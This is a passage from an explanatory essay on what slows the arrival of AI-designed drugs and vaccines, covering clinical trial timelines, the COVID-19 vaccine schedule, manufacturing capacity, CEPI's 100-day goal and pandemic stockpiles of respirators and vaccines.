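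Early results for drugs discovered with AI are encouraging but limited. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted the drugs that had completed trials. In phase 1, 21 of 24 had succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, four of ten had. If AI made no difference, four or more successes in ten phase 2 trials would still happen about a third of the time.

Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, has taken longer to test than to design. Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick the biological target and to design the molecule, and says it had a candidate within 18 months. It announced the candidate in February 2021, and the results of a phase 2 trial appeared in *Nature Medicine* more than four years later, in June 2025. The 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Those on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on the placebo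 lost 20. The result justifies a larger trial, which is still needed because each group had fewer than 20 people.

A few drugs have gone further. In December 2025 the Japanese company Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. Its designers relied heavily on computer simulations of how molecules bind, and also on machine learning, so people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug.

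Trials are slow partly because bodies respond slowly and patients are hard to find. Suppose a trial needs 1,000 patients, its hospitals recruit 50 a month, and doctors must follow each patient for a year. The trial takes 32 months. If AI searches medical records and doubles the rate of recruitment, it takes 22. Faster recruitment cannot bring it below 12 months unless regulators accept an earlier sign that the drug is working. They already do for some diseases. For example, they approve drugs that lower cholesterol before trials have measured the effect on heart attacks. Amodei's estimate that an excellent drug could get through in about a year depends on shortcuts of this kind and on an effect large enough for a small trial to detect.

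A company must also show regulators that its factory makes the drug reliably. Contract manufacturers can make many simple pills in existing plants, but drugs grown in living cells may need a new plant, which usually takes several years to build and test. Converting an existing plant is quicker. BioNTech announced in September 2020 that it would buy a factory in Marburg, Germany, from Novartis, and in March 2021 European regulators approved the factory to make COVID-19 vaccine. It already had trained staff and suitable equipment, and BioNTech planned to make up to a billion doses a year there.

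### What took time in the COVID-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health finalised the design of their vaccine two days later. American regulators authorised it on 18 December, 342 days after the sequence appeared.

| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Days |
|---|---|
| Designing it | 2 |
| Making the first batch and preparing the first trial | 63 |
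| Early trials of safety and dose | 133 |
| Large trial, up to the first result | 112 |
| Further analysis, application and authorisation | 32 |

An AI model that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. AI could save more time on other diseases, because this design was quick only after years of research. Scientists had learned from related coronaviruses how to hold the crucial protein in the right shape, and others had spent decades on the mRNA method, which gives the body genetic instructions for making that protein. By contrast, forty years of work on HIV have produced no vaccine. AI could also save much more time against a pathogen from a less-studied family.

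The large trial needed about 30,000 volunteers. Each received two doses four weeks apart, and the researchers began counting infections two weeks after the second, so nobody could contribute to the main result for at least 42 days. The researchers then had to wait for people to fall ill. If 1% of 15,000 people on a placebo catch the disease each month, 150 cases appear in one month, but at 0.1% that takes ten months. A vaccine trial can therefore take longer when public health measures have nearly stopped the disease than when it is spreading widely.

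Researchers can avoid that wait by deliberately infecting healthy volunteers. British scientists gave the coronavirus to 36 young adults in 2021, but they began after the first vaccines were in use. Such trials need few people, but the risks are hard to justify when there is no good treatment. The trials also show little about how a vaccine works in people who are old or sick.

For most of the world, making the COVID-19 vaccines took longer than testing them. Governments had paid companies to start manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, which saved months. But Moderna had only about 20 million doses for the United States by the end of 2020, compared with the 807 million it shipped in 2021. By the end of 2021, people had received about nine billion doses of all vaccines combined, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

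The shortage came mainly from the difficulty of making the mRNA pure enough, wrapping it in fatty particles, filling billions of vials and keeping them cold. The amount of mRNA needed was small. One dose of Pfizer's original vaccine contained 30 micrograms, so two doses for each of eight billion people would need about 480 kilograms. Speed also caused mistakes. Workers at a Baltimore factory run by Emergent BioSolutions mixed up ingredients for two vaccines and ruined about 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's. Like the staff at Stepnogorsk, they were running another organisation's process in their own plant.

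### Plans for a faster vaccine

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccines, wants to have one ready for first use within 100 days of the discovery of a dangerous new pathogen. The first COVID-19 vaccine to be authorised after a large trial took 326 days. CEPI wants scientists to develop and test prototype vaccines for each major family of viruses in advance, so that in an emergency they would need to change only part of the design. Hospitals would have trials ready to start, and factories would keep a production method they could quickly adapt.

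A hundred days is long enough for the 42 days that two doses require, but not for the rest of a trial like Moderna's. Regulators would have to authorise the vaccine for some people based on their immune response and on earlier trials of the prototype. They would learn about some side effects later, as they already do with the rarest ones. If a side effect affects one person in 100,000, a trial that vaccinates 15,000 people has only a 14% chance of including even one case.

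Barnsley and colleagues (2024) estimated that a COVID-19 vaccine within 100 days would have prevented about eight million more deaths, or about 11 million if countries had also invested in factories and health services. These figures come from a model of one pandemic and would differ for a deadlier or faster-spreading disease. They suggest that early approval would save considerably more lives if there were enough factories to make the vaccine.

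### When a small attack meets a large defence

An attacker who uses a contagious agent needs little material, but the defenders may need billions of vaccine doses, masks and tests. If they start production only after the outbreak begins, they have to catch up with an agent that multiplies on its own.

Production capacity limited the US supply of masks in 2020. The health department estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion N95 respirators (close-fitting masks that filter the air) in a year. The national stockpile held about 12 million usable ones. The manufacturer 3M doubled its worldwide output within about two months, to 1.1 billion a year, but at that rate it would have needed more than three years to meet the US estimate alone.

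The number of respirators a country needs to stockpile depends heavily on the type it buys. Suppose 20 million people must keep working in person, such as nurses, drivers and power-station staff. Giving each of them one disposable respirator a day for six months would take about 3.6 billion. Reusable rubber respirators last for years, so 20 million of them, with spare filters, would do the same job. At an assumed $30 each, the respirators would cost $600 million, and workers could have them at home before an attack. The country could then protect these workers from the first day, without knowing which pathogen had caused the outbreak.

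Vaccines can also remove the imbalance, but only against an agent someone has foreseen. The United States says it holds enough smallpox vaccine for everyone in the country, so it already has a defence against a smallpox attack. That stock would do nothing against a new coronavirus. Antibiotics work more broadly than vaccines, since they treat many bacterial diseases, including anthrax, if people receive them early enough.

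Stockpiles have to be replaced, but governments tend to lose interest after an emergency. The United States distributed about 85 million N95 respirators during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not replaced most of them by 2020. When mpox, a relative of smallpox, spread in 2022, most of the country's supply of a newer and safer smallpox vaccine had expired. Attackers therefore have a material advantage over a government that waits for an outbreak before buying supplies, but little advantage over one that has already bought reusable masks and maintained them. Even against the prepared government, an attacker would keep a lead of at least several months if the whole population had to be vaccinated against an unfamiliar disease.

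### Which delays people could remove

Britain's RECOVERY trial shows how much of the delay in testing a medicine can be avoided. It enrolled its first COVID-19 patient on 19 March 2020, and 89 days later, on 16 June, the researchers announced that the cheap steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. At least 28 days of that wait were unavoidable, because the researchers counted how many patients had died by then. The trial was fast without any new scientific discovery, because the health service ran it in hospitals across the country with very simple paperwork and factories already made the drug.

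Permission can change faster than any other limit in this section. A regulator can start reviewing data before a trial ends, as several did in 2020, and a grid operator can let a data centre connect early if its owner agrees to switch it off when power is short. Both decisions carry risks, and the official who makes them may get the blame if something goes wrong. Fukuyama adds that other priorities compete for money. In his example of a city's water supply, the finance minister would rather spend on something else and can't raise taxes to pay for a new system.

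Funding adds capacity more slowly, because it has to pay for construction and training, but that work can start before the capacity is needed. In the Modern War Institute article, Lavelle recommends expanding laboratories and test ranges now, so that they don't hold up the designs AI will produce. He cites the P-51 Mustang, an American fighter of the Second World War, which engineers transformed by fitting a different engine after pilots reported that it performed badly at altitude. A test site, like a spare vaccine factory, looks wasteful until a better design needs it.

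Governments can also cut support for vaccine development. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, saying the vaccines did not protect well enough against respiratory infections. Many scientists disagreed, partly because no other method has delivered a new vaccine as quickly in a pandemic. The plan for a vaccine in 100 days relies on factories and prototypes that somebody must keep paying for between outbreaks.
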